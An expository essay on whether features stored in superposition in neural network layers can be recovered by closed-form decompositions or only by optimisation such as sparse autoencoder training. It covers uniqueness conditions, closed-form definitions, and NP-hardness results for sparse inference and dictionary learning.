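# Whether recovering features in superposition requires optimisation or can be done in closed form

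## Superposition and the two recovery problems

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer turns each input, such as a word in its context or an image, into a list of d numbers called its activation. A feature is a property of the input that the activation carries, such as the text being in French or the picture containing a curve at a certain angle. In superposition, features share coordinates instead of each having its own, so researchers in interpretability (the field that studies what trained networks compute internally) have to unmix an activation before they can read its features. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train by gradient descent. Whether unmixing requires optimisation or can be done by a fixed, deterministic decomposition depends a good deal on which of two problems one is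 trying to solve.

The standard model of superposition is linear. Each of the m features has a direction aᵢ, a vector of d numbers with length one, and a value xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation is the sum of the directions, each scaled by its value:

y = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + xₘaₘ = Ax

The d by m matrix A, whose columns are the directions, is the dictionary. The vector x is the code, and the set of its non-zero entries is the support. Superposition means that m is greater than d. The model also assumes that only a few features, k of them, are active on any one input. The model is an approximation, because one direction per feature cannot describe a quantity that varies along a curve or spans several dimensions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that language models contain some quantities of both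 kinds.

### Why a layer would hold more features than dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their inputs were artificial features, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each network used a matrix to compress these values into fewer dimensions, then reconstructed them using the transpose of that matrix, an added constant and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). With five features, two dimensions and every feature always active, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network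 never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

Shi and colleagues give a small example of why it helps for features to share a dimension. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, point in opposite directions along one dimension, so that y = x₁ − x₂. If we read a positive y as the first feature and a negative y as the second, we make an error only when both are present, because they cancel and both look absent. The expected squared error is 2p². If we instead reserve the dimension for the first feature and always guess zero for the second, the expected squared error is p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller.

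A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d, so larger layers have far more room. Features stored in almost perpendicular directions interfere, which makes one active feature look like several others being slightly active. Interference is infrequent if features are rare, and many plausible features of language are very rare. Elhage and colleagues gave the example of themselves, whom language models have information about but who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens (word fragments). They also warned that it was very unclear how much of the toy result carries over to real networks. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) consider the evidence from trained models ample by now. One of their examples is the vector for the word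 "tie", a mixture whose main components lie near words for clothing and words for competition records.

### Three directions in a plane

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to show that different codes can produce the same activation when m exceeds d. Suppose a colour has to fit into two numbers, and red, green and blue are represented by the unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. A dark red with the code (1/3, 0, 0) and a medium salmon with the code (1, 2/3, 2/3) both produce the activation (1/3, 0).

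This happens because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount t to all three entries of a code doesn't change the activation. Every code of the form (1/3 + t, t, t) therefore fits the dark red equally well. White, with all three colours at full strength, gives the same activation as black, and as Shi and colleagues remark of this arrangement, no decoder can separate two patterns that coincide. The same problem arises in any layer with m greater than d, because A always sends some non-zero codes to zero, and adding one of them to the true code leaves y unchanged.

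A sparsity limit removes the ambiguity. Suppose each code may have at most two non-zero entries, none of them negative. On the line (1/3 + t, t, t), all three entries are positive when t is positive, and at least two are negative when t is negative, so only t = 0 is allowed. The limit excludes salmon and white, and each remaining colour has its own activation.

Uniqueness here depends on the ban on negative values. If codes may have either sign, then (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2) all have two non-zero entries and all produce (3/2, √3/2). With this dictionary, signed codes are guaranteed to be unique only for k = 1.

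### When a sparse code is unique

How strict the limit must be depends on the dictionary. The sharpest general criterion uses the spark of A, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent (some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, gives the zero vector). Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, prove the uniqueness theorem in a few lines. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k non-zero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and A sends it to zero, so A has 2k or fewer dependent columns. If

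spark(A) > 2k

that is impossible, and at most one k-sparse code fits any activation. The three colours have spark 3, which gives k = 1 and agrees with the signed case above. The spark can be at most d + 1. A dictionary with random Gaussian entries reaches that maximum with probability 1, so for directions in general position uniqueness holds up to about d/2 active features.

Computing the spark, unfortunately, means searching through subsets of columns, and Bruckstein and colleagues rate it at least as difficult as finding the sparsest code in the first place. Coherence is a cheaper substitute. It is the largest overlap between two different feature directions,

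μ = max |aᵢ · aⱼ| over all i ≠ j

and computing it takes only a comparison of pairs. Since the spark is never less than 1 + 1/μ, any k below (1 + 1/μ)/2 guarantees uniqueness. But coherence cannot be as small as one likes. The Welch bound sets a floor for any m unit vectors in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The three colours meet their floor of 1/2 exactly, so they are as spread out as three directions in a plane can be. For a layer of 4,096 dimensions with a million features, the floor is about 0.0156. Even a perfectly spread dictionary of that size would have a coherence guarantee for at most 32 active features, whereas the largest possible spark would allow 2,048. Coherence is a pessimistic measure because it treats every overlap as if it were as large as the worst one and all of them could add up.

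The restricted isometry property, or RIP, looks at sets of columns instead of pairs. A dictionary has it at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every code x with at most s non-zero entries. In words, A nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code. With s = 2k and δ below 1, the difference between two distinct k-sparse codes keeps some length after A has acted on it, so the codes cannot collide. If δ is small they also stay well apart, which helps when the activation contains noise. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, note, random Gaussian dictionaries have the property with high probability once d is of the order of k ln(m/k). That grows only logarithmically with the number of features. Training does not draw feature directions at random, however, so anyone who wants to apply the guarantee to a real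 network has to argue separately that its dictionary behaves well enough.

### Known and unknown dictionaries

These conditions all apply to a known dictionary A. *Sparse inference* is the task of finding the code x of an activation y when A is given. *Dictionary learning* is the task of finding A itself from a large collection of activations whose codes are unknown.

Sparse inference has the longer history. In signal processing, an engineer usually picks the dictionary. Bruckstein and colleagues, for example, describe combining sinusoids, which suit musical sounds, with wavelets, which suit images with sharp edges, to represent a signal that contains both kinds of structure. According to *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019), work on dictionaries with more columns than rows began with ready-made collections like these and sought only the codes; Olshausen and Field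 introduced estimating the dictionary from data in 1996. Classical compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing a sparse signal from few measurements, also assumes the matrix is known.

A trained network does not come with a list of its feature directions, so interpretability researchers must both find the directions and recover each activation's code, meaning its feature values. Elhage and colleagues separated these two problems in 2022. They wrote that if one could enumerate the features, compressed sensing could with high probability "unfold" the activations into those of a larger network without superposition. They described finding the directions after training as a fairly standard dictionary-learning problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues make the same distinction by asking whether an activation determines its code once the dictionary is given, and whether the activations determine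 the dictionary.

Even when the codes can be recovered from a known dictionary, the dictionary may not be recoverable from the activations alone. If the codes are unrestricted, then for any invertible m by m matrix M, the dictionary AM with codes M⁻¹x yields the same activations as A with codes x. Sparsity narrows the choice but need not settle it, as a variation on the colour example shows. Suppose every input activates exactly two of the three colours, each pair equally often, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone who knows the red, green and blue directions can decode every activation. But the activations are spread evenly over a regular hexagon, which looks the same after a half turn. The half turn carries red, green and blue to cyan, magenta and yellow, which explain the same points equally well with equally sparse codes. No algorithm could choose between the two dictionaries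 from these data, however long it ran. Inputs with a single active colour would distinguish them, because those inputs would cluster on the lines from the hexagon's centre to only three of its six corners.

### The argument that recovery needs optimisation

The case for optimisation, reconstructed here from claims that different authors make separately, runs as follows.

1. When m is greater than d, no linear map inverts A.
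2. Finding the sparsest code that reproduces an activation is computationally hard.
3. Closed-form decompositions are linear, or they return at most d directions.
4. Therefore recovering features in superposition needs optimisation.

The first premise is linear algebra. Barin-Pacela and colleagues build on it to separate two claims that they find researchers often conflate: that a network encodes its features linearly, and that a linear map can recover them. The minimum-norm solution, x̂ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y, takes one matrix multiplication and gives a code that reproduces the activation exactly. Of all the codes that do so, it has the smallest Euclidean norm, but it is seldom the sparse one. For the dark red, it gives (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), in which all three colours are active and two have negative coefficients.

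The second premise has long-standing support. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, wrote that finding the sparsest representation in general "requires a combinatorial optimization process", and the problem is in fact NP-hard. But a network's dictionary and codes need not resemble the worst case. Hardness alone also gives no reason to prefer an optimiser to a formula, because if no method can find the sparsest code efficiently, gradient descent can't either.

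The third premise bears on both recovery problems, and the familiar methods fit it. Principal component analysis takes the eigenvectors of a d by d covariance matrix, which has at most d linearly independent eigenvectors, all perpendicular. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources, commonly begins by rescaling the data so that only a rotation remains to be found. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* explains that this step fails in superposition because a matrix with more columns than rows cannot have full column rank, so no rescaling makes its columns perpendicular.

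The premise is false as a claim about every possible formula, though, and the three colours provide a counterexample. Subtracting the smallest entry of an activation's minimum-norm code from all three entries recovers every non-negative code with at most two active colours. For the dark red, (2/9, −1/9, −1/9) becomes (1/3, 0, 0), which is the correct code. This rule is nonlinear but needs no search or iteration. It works because A maps only one line of codes to zero, the line on which all three entries are equal. With thousands of surplus features, A maps a space of thousands of dimensions to zero, and subtracting one number from every entry is no longer enough. The rule also requires a known dictionary, so it does not solve dictionary learning.

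## What "closed form", "optimisation" and "training" mean

The rule that decodes two-colour mixtures is a closed form by any standard, since it takes one matrix multiplication and one subtraction. Most methods are harder to label. People can agree on every step of an algorithm and still disagree about whether it is a closed form, because they use the term for different properties. It can mean that an explicit formula replaces iteration, that the answer does not minimise anything, that the method always reaches the best answer, that it gives the same output on every run, or that it involves no gradient descent. These properties often occur together, but several textbook methods have only some of them.

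### Closed forms and permitted operations

Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, compare definitions from dictionaries, websites and research papers, and conclude that the notion varies between communities and periods. Most of the definitions treat a closed form as an expression built in finitely many steps from a set of permitted operations, but people disagree about what belongs in the set. It usually includes arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms but not infinite sums, although anyone can name an infinite sum as a function and add it to the set.

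Whether a number has a closed form depends on which operations are permitted. Chow's *What is a closed-form number?* discusses the equation 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 = 0, whose roots can't be written using only arithmetic and nth roots. They can be written explicitly if elliptic or hypergeometric functions are also permitted, as can the roots of every other polynomial. Chow proposes permitting only arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. He proves that the five roots then have no closed form, provided that Schanuel's conjecture, a well-known conjecture about exponentials, is true. A shorter list of operations doesn't necessarily generate fewer numbers. According to *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (2026), the single operation exp(x) − log(y), starting from the number 1, generates exactly the same numbers as Chow's list.

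Borwein and Crandall regard Chow's set as the smallest plausible one and prefer a larger one. For example, they accept the Lambert W function, which returns the y that solves yeʸ = x, and which computer algebra systems evaluate like any other standard function. They also see little point in treating a root of Chow's quintic differently from a root of 2x⁴ − 10x + 5, even though only the second can be written in radicals. They distinguish closed forms that give analytic insight from those that are good enough for effective computation. The second kind matters more for feature recovery, because researchers won't study a formula for a million feature values. They need to know how long the method takes and whether its output is right.

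### Minimisers that have a formula

An optimisation problem has an objective and usually some constraints on the candidate answers. The objective is a function that assigns a number to every candidate, and the solution is the permitted candidate with the lowest number. "Optimisation" can also mean a procedure that starts from a candidate and keeps improving it. Solving an optimisation problem does not always require such a procedure.

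Least squares is the standard example. Suppose we already know which features are active on an input, and let B contain only their columns of the dictionary, which we assume to be linearly independent. The values x that bring Bx closest to the activation y minimise ‖y − Bx‖². Setting the gradient, −2Bᵀ(y − Bx), to zero gives

x = (BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀy

and this is the global minimum, because the objective is convex (any straight line between two points on its graph lies on or above the graph). So once the support is known, the feature values follow from a formula. The hard part of sparse inference is finding the support.

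The claim that recovery needs optimisation is only interesting if it means that no formula can replace the search. If it meant only that the right features minimise some objective, it would be true of every method. Almost any answer minimises something. For instance, the solution of an equation g(x) = 0 minimises g(x)².

### The singular value decomposition

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, writes any matrix Y as a sum

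Y = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, the vᵢ are too, and the singular values σᵢ are non-negative and in descending order. If each column of Y is an activation, the uᵢ are directions in activation space. Principal component analysis is the same computation after one subtracts the mean activation.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, the first r terms of this sum add up to the matrix of rank at most r with the smallest squared distance from Y. That squared distance is the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values. This minimisation problem is not even convex, because the average of two matrices of rank one usually has rank two.

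A linear autoencoder, which has no biases or nonlinearities, multiplies each activation by one matrix to get r numbers, then by another to get back to d. Its reconstructions of a whole dataset form a matrix of rank at most r, so training cannot reduce its squared error below that of the truncated SVD. It can match the SVD by using u₁ to uᵣ as both encoder and decoder. Gradient descent and the SVD can therefore reach the same optimum, but the SVD needs no learning rate. This argument does not apply to a sparse autoencoder, which adds a nonlinearity and a sparsity constraint or penalty, and usually has more hidden units than the activation has dimensions.

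Still, the SVD has no formula in radicals. The singular values of Y are the square roots of the eigenvalues of YYᵀ, and the eigenvalues of a matrix are the roots of a polynomial whose degree is the size of the matrix. By the Abel–Ruffini theorem, the general polynomial of degree five or more has no solution in radicals. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15* explains that every polynomial has a "companion matrix" whose eigenvalues are its roots, so a general formula for eigenvalues would also be a formula for roots. All general eigenvalue methods must therefore iterate, and in general they approach the exact answer without reaching it.

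Singular values can't always be written in radicals either, even though YYᵀ is symmetric and companion matrices are not. *The Galois Complexity of Graph Drawing* (Bannister, Devanny and colleagues, 2014) describes a graph with nine vertices whose Laplacian, a symmetric matrix of integers that encodes the graph's edges, has only one eigenvalue that can be written in radicals, namely 0. Since a Laplacian has no negative eigenvalues, its eigenvalues are also its singular values.

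Bannister and colleagues then permit more operations, such as solving any polynomial equation up to some fixed degree, but no fixed degree is enough for all matrices. Their examples are rings of p vertices, with p prime, whose matrices of connections have eigenvalues 2cos(2πk/p). For infinitely many p, computing these eigenvalues requires solving equations whose degree grows at least as fast as p^0.677. The eigenvalues still have a closed form if cosines are permitted.

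In practice the iteration causes little trouble. The simplest version, the power method, repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), (14, 13) and (41, 40), and its direction approaches that of (1, 1), the leading eigenvector. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the error shrinks about threefold with each step, and almost any other starting vector would lead to the same line. Standard software uses faster methods that are just as dependable, so people sometimes speak as if they weren't iterative. The same MIT OpenCourseWare summaries that call all eigenvalue methods iterative also describe LAPACK, the standard library for such computations, as providing "direct solvers". Bannister and colleagues object to a similar habit in graph drawing, where eigenvector layouts have a reputation for being exact.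 They prefer to say that a single solution exists and can be approximated efficiently, which is also a fair description of principal component analysis.

Giving each entry of the matrix its own weight in the squared error is a small change to the objective, but the truncated SVD is then in general no longer the best low-rank approximation. The usual methods for this weighted problem are local searches, which are not guaranteed to find the best approximation.

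### Soft-thresholding

A preference for sparse codes does not by itself rule out a formula either. A common way to express that preference is to minimise

½‖y − Ax‖² + λ(|x₁| + … + |xₘ|)

where the positive number λ sets how much the code must pay for large entries. This is the L1-penalised problem, a relative of basis pursuit that tolerates some error in the reconstruction.

Suppose first that there is no superposition, so that m = d and the feature directions are perpendicular. Let z = Aᵀy, the list of inner products between the activation and each direction. Multiplying by Aᵀ is then a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths, so ‖y − Ax‖² equals ‖z − x‖². The objective splits into a separate problem for each feature:

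minimise ½(zᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ|xᵢ|

For positive xᵢ the derivative is xᵢ − zᵢ + λ, which is zero at xᵢ = zᵢ − λ. That point is positive only if zᵢ > λ. For negative xᵢ the derivative is xᵢ − zᵢ − λ, which gives xᵢ = zᵢ + λ, and that is negative only if zᵢ < −λ. When zᵢ lies between −λ and λ, the objective falls all the way up to zero and rises after it, so the minimum is at xᵢ = 0. All three cases fit into one expression:

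xᵢ = sign(zᵢ) · max(|zᵢ| − λ, 0)

This operation, called soft-thresholding, sets small entries to zero and shrinks the others towards zero by λ. With λ = 1, it turns (3, −0.5, 1.2) into (2, 0, 0.2). If the code must also be non-negative, the formula becomes max(zᵢ − λ, 0), which is a ReLU with a bias of −λ. So if the dictionary is orthonormal, a single-layer encoder like those used in sparse autoencoders solves a sparse optimisation problem exactly.

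In superposition the directions overlap and the problem no longer splits. For the three colours,

‖Ax‖² = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃

so the best value for red depends on the values of green and blue. The problem is still convex, and in a sense it still has a formula. Once we know which entries are positive, negative and zero, the rest is linear algebra much like least squares. But m features allow 3ᵐ such patterns, about 3.5 billion for only 20 features, and most of the work lies in finding the right one. A definition of "closed form" that sets no limit on the length of the formula would admit this one too.

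Alternatively, one can ignore the cross terms and use soft-thresholding as an approximation. Borwein and Crandall report a similar remark by Steve Wright, from a lecture on sparse optimisation, that when the exact analytic solution is intractable, a simplifying assumption may lead to a practical closed-form approximation, and the data may not be good enough to justify an exact solution.

### Starting points, seeds and training

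In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe give neural network training as an example of local optimisation, which looks for a point better than those near it. Local methods can handle very large problems, but they need an initial guess and often tuning, and they don't show how far the result is from the best possible one.

Gradient descent can miss the lowest minimum even for a function of one variable. The function f(t) = 3t⁴ + 4t³ − 12t² has two minima, one at t = 1 with value −5 and a lower one at t = −2 with value −32. Gradient descent with small steps ends at t = 1 from any positive starting point and at t = −2 from any negative one. Nothing near t = 1 indicates that a lower minimum exists.

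Neural network training usually starts from a random initial guess, and the seed is the number that fixes the random number generator's output. Two seeds may therefore lead to two different results. Fixing the seed makes training deterministic, but it does not show that the result is the best one. Gradient descent on f from t = 1/2 is deterministic and returns the worse minimum every time. Conversely, the power method can start from a random vector and still find the same line on practically every run.

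*Training* means adjusting a function's parameters by gradient descent on a set of examples, usually to apply the function to new inputs later. Principal component analysis learns from data and minimises an objective, but it involves no training in this sense. Solving a new convex problem for each activation is optimisation without training. A sparse autoencoder needs a long non-convex search to produce its dictionary and encoder, but the encoder then computes the features of each new activation in a single pass.

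The table sets out the combinations.

| Method | Explicit formula | Answer minimises an objective | Global minimum guaranteed | Depends on starting point | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with a known support | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Truncated SVD | not in radicals | yes | yes | no, unless singular values tie | no |
| L1 penalty, orthonormal dictionary | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
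| L1 penalty, superposition, convex solver | only as a huge list of cases | yes | yes | no, if the minimiser is unique | no |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | no | the search aims for this | no | it can | yes |

### Five classes of method

A single line between "closed form" and "optimisation" would have to cut across this table somewhere arbitrary. Five classes describe the methods better.

1. A *fixed linear map* multiplies every activation by the same matrix. The minimum-norm solution is an example.
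2. *One-pass decoding* may add a bias and a simple nonlinearity to the linear map, and applies them once. This class includes soft-thresholding, the encoder of a finished sparse autoencoder and the rule for the three colours.
3. *A fixed number of algebraic or spectral steps* means a sequence whose length one can state before seeing the data. Each step is ordinary matrix algebra or the computation of eigenvectors or singular vectors. Counting an eigenvector computation as one step adds it to the permitted operations, which is a convention, though a reasonable one given how dependable the software is.
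4. *Iteration with a proven global answer* repeats a step until the result is accurate enough, and a proof guarantees that it approaches the best value of the objective. Convex solvers, including those for basis pursuit, belong here.
5. *Non-convex local search* improves a starting guess without such a proof. Training a sparse autoencoder belongs here. If someone proves that a particular search succeeds under stated assumptions, then under those assumptions it moves to the fourth class.

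"Closed form" usually covers roughly the first three classes and "optimisation" the last two, while greedy solvers such as orthogonal matching pursuit don't fit neatly under either label. The classes describe only how a method computes its answer. A method can do the computation without error and still get the features wrong, as the minimum-norm solution does for the dark red.

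## What the hardness results rule out

The second premise in the argument for optimisation is that finding the sparsest code is computationally hard. This has been proved, as has a similar result for dictionary learning, but neither result distinguishes optimisation from closed-form methods.

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

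### Hardness of both recovery problems

Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that for an arbitrary matrix A, vector y and error tolerance, it is NP-hard to find the code with the fewest non-zero entries that reproduces y to within the tolerance. He showed that an efficient method for this task would also solve exact cover by 3-sets, a puzzle already known to be as hard as anything in NP. The puzzle is to decide, given d objects and a list of m triplets of them, whether some of the triplets together contain every object exactly once. With six objects, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} form an exact cover, but {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} do not, because they use object 3 twice and leave out object 6.

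NGuyen, Soussen and colleagues (2019), in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, set out a version of the construction. Each triplet becomes a column of A, with a 1 for each of its three objects and 0 elsewhere, and y is a column of d ones. A code with k non-zero entries can affect at most 3k entries of y, so it needs at least d/3 of them to reproduce y. If it manages with exactly d/3, no two of its columns can overlap, and its support is an exact cover. Conversely, any exact cover gives a code of that size. An algorithm that always found the sparsest code would therefore solve the puzzle. (Scaling the columns to length one changes the values in the code but not its support.)

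NGuyen and colleagues point out that the problem stays NP-hard when codes must be non-negative, because the code in this construction contains only zeros and ones. Non-negativity therefore does not make sparse inference easy in general, although it made two-colour mixtures unique.

Finding a code that is only nearly the sparsest is also hard in general. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, showed that it is NP-hard to guarantee a code with at most (1 − α) ln m times the minimum number of non-zero entries, for any α between 0 and 1.

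Tillmann's main result concerns dictionary learning. Given a matrix Y whose columns are activations, and a number of features m, the task is to find a dictionary A and codes X such that AX = Y and X has as few non-zero entries as possible. The number of activations must exceed m, since otherwise each activation could serve as its own feature. Tillmann proved that this task is NP-hard even when m = d, where there is no superposition. The problem is then to find an invertible matrix B for which BY has as few non-zero entries as possible, with A = B⁻¹ as the dictionary. Once A is known, multiplying an activation by B gives its code. Dictionary learning can therefore be hard even when sparse inference is trivial, and this hardness does not depend on the first premise, that no linear map inverts A when m exceeds d.

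Approximation is also hard. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total number of non-zero entries within a certain factor of the optimum, and that factor grows faster than any power of log d. Tillmann left open the versions with an L1 objective or with noise, which are closer to what a sparse autoencoder minimises.

### What a worst-case result covers

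If P ≠ NP, these theorems imply that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. They don't identify those inputs, so an algorithm may still succeed on all the inputs anyone cares about. In the theorem on sparse inference, the dictionary is part of the input, so an algorithm must work for every matrix of every size. An interpretability researcher only wants to decode many activations from one layer of one network, using a single dictionary.

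The hardness results also require the number of active features to grow with the size of the problem. Bruckstein and colleagues estimate that testing every set of k columns takes on the order of mᵏdk² operations. For any fixed k, this is polynomial in m and d, so exhaustive search formally counts as efficient, though even at k = 5 it would be infeasible for a million features.

Gradient descent for any reasonable number of steps is an efficient algorithm, so the theorems apply to it as much as to a matrix formula. Random starting points don't avoid the problem, because complexity theorists think efficient randomised algorithms are also very unlikely to solve NP-hard problems. If a network's features are as hard to recover as the worst case, neither training a sparse autoencoder nor applying a short formula will reliably recover them. The theorems don't apply to features that are easier to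 recover, so they give no reason to expect a formula to fail on those. There may well be dictionaries that iterative solvers can decode and short formulas cannot, but NP-hardness can't show this because it applies to all efficient algorithms. Showing it requires a result about a restricted class of methods, such as one-pass decoders.

Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, give a separate proof that dictionary learning is NP-hard, then propose an optimisation method for it. They guarantee only that the method converges to stationary points, where no small change improves the objective to first order. A stationary point can be far from the best dictionary, like the minimum at t = 1 in the one-variable example.

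The premise may appeal partly because of the word "optimisation". Donoho and Elad wrote that finding the sparsest representation in general requires combinatorial optimisation, by which they meant a search through sets of columns. *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations* (Jokar and Pfetsch, 2007) carries out such a search by branch-and-cut, which discards whole groups of candidates once a bound shows that none of them can be the best. This method finds a true optimum if it finishes, but the time it needs can grow exponentially, and nobody trains sparse autoencoders this way.

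A more modest reading of the premise is that hardness justifies heuristics. Tillmann himself concludes that his results give a theoretical reason for using inexact methods without performance guarantees. This fairly defends sparse autoencoders against the complaint that their training might miss the best dictionary. But a spectral method that returns approximately the right directions is also a heuristic, and only experiments or more specific theorems can show which works better on real activations.

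The interpretability paper *DB-KSVD* tests whether a more sophisticated algorithm can find better solutions than a sparse autoencoder, which uses a simple linear encoder on an NP-hard problem. An alternating optimiser, applied to embeddings from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, achieved results competitive with those of sparse autoencoders on six SAEBench metrics. The paper concludes that sparse autoencoders do find strong solutions. The similar scores are some evidence for that, but two heuristics can also score alike because they miss the same features.

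### A formula that tries every support

Suppose the dictionary is known and spark(A) > 2k, so that no two codes with at most k active features produce the same activation. Then sparse inference has an explicit solution. For each set S of k features, let A_S contain their columns, which are linearly independent, and let x_S be their least-squares values. The squared error they leave is

r_S = ‖y − A_S x_S‖²

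If exactly k features are active, r_S is zero for the true support and positive for every other set of k. (If two sets both had zero error, they would give two codes for the same activation. By uniqueness the codes would be equal, and their support would have to fit inside the overlap of the two sets, which has fewer than k members.)

Choosing the set with zero error may look like a search, but arithmetic can do it. Multiply each x_S, filled out with zeros to length m, by the errors of all the *other* sets, add up the results and normalise:

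x = Σ_S (x_S · ∏_{T≠S} r_T) / Σ_S (∏_{T≠S} r_T)

The true support's error is zero, so every product that includes it is also zero. Only the true support's own term remains, and the division cancels its weight. For the dark red (1/3, 0) with k = 1, the least-squares values are 1/3 for red and −1/6 for both green and blue, and the errors are 0, 1/12 and 1/12. Red's weight is 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144, and the other two weights are zero. The formula returns the correct code, (1/3, 0, 0).

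This expression uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and its length is known before any data arrive. It needs no stopping rule, starting guess or learning rate, so it belongs to the third of the five classes, a fixed number of algebraic or spectral steps. If fewer than k features are active, several sets have zero error and the formula becomes 0/0, but those sets all give the same code, so any of them will do. With noisy activations no error is exactly zero, so one would pick the set with the smallest error, which adds comparisons to the permitted operations.

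The number of sets is the binomial coefficient C(m, k). A toy network with 32 features, 2 of them active, has 496 sets, and a laptop can solve the corresponding two-variable least-squares problems almost instantly. With 16,384 features, a modest size for a sparse autoencoder, and 32 active, there are about 10⁹⁹ sets. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ sets per second would need more than 10⁸¹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

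A closed form exists whenever the codes are unique, but at realistic sizes it is far too long to use. If P ≠ NP, no efficient procedure can turn every dictionary into a short formula that always returns a sparsest code. Short formulas can still work for particular dictionaries, as soft-thresholding does when the directions are perpendicular.

### How a real dictionary may differ from the hard cases

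The dictionaries in the exact-cover construction are a poor model of a layer with many nearly perpendicular features. After scaling to unit length, two triplets that share one object have an inner product of 1/3, and two that share two objects have 2/3. If any triplets overlap, the coherence guarantee covers only one active feature, but the construction activates one feature for every three dimensions. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1,365 features on a single input.

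Some of these dictionaries also don't determine the features. If the list contains {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 6} and {3, 4, 5}, the first two columns have the same sum as the last two, so a pair of active features has two equally sparse explanations.

Bruckstein and colleagues restrict the hardness result to "the general case" and add that practical algorithms provably find the code when it is sparse enough. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) proved this for both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit on a wide class of dictionaries with small overlaps, and *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* (Donoho and Tanner, 2006) described similar success for certain "typical" systems of equations. Another argument is that the network's later layers have to use the features after only a few fixed operations, so they cannot be solving NP-hard problems to do so.

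Still, a trained dictionary might fall outside the favourable class. Features with related meanings could have similar directions, and if just one pair among a million had an inner product of 1/2, the coherence guarantee for the whole dictionary would cover only one active feature. Guarantees based on the restricted isometry property are less pessimistic, but the property is much harder to check.

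### Certifying the restricted isometry property

Checking the restricted isometry property directly for codes with up to s non-zero entries means examining every set of s columns. Guaranteeing unique codes for 32 active features requires s = 64, and 16,384 features have more than 10¹⁸⁰ sets of that size. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proves that no efficient test exists unless P = NP, because such a test would also reveal whether a matrix has s linearly dependent columns. The smallest s for which it does is the matrix's spark. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proves that computing the spark is NP-hard, which researchers had long asserted without proof.

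Any integer matrix can be scaled down to a matrix A that lengthens no vector. Scaling doesn't change which columns are dependent, and it makes the upper half of the property, ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖², true automatically. If some s columns are dependent, A sends a non-zero sparse code to zero, so the lower half fails for every δ below 1. If no s columns are dependent, the determinant of A_SᵀA_S before scaling is at least 1 for every set S of s columns, because the original entries were integers. That keeps its smallest eigenvalue above a known positive number, so the property holds for some δ below 1 that one can calculate in advance. Testing the property at that δ therefore determines whether any s columns are dependent.

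The δ in this proof is extremely close to 1, too close to guarantee much stability against noise. The proof alone might therefore leave open the possibility of a rougher test that distinguishes good dictionaries from bad ones. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the hardness result to approximate certification.

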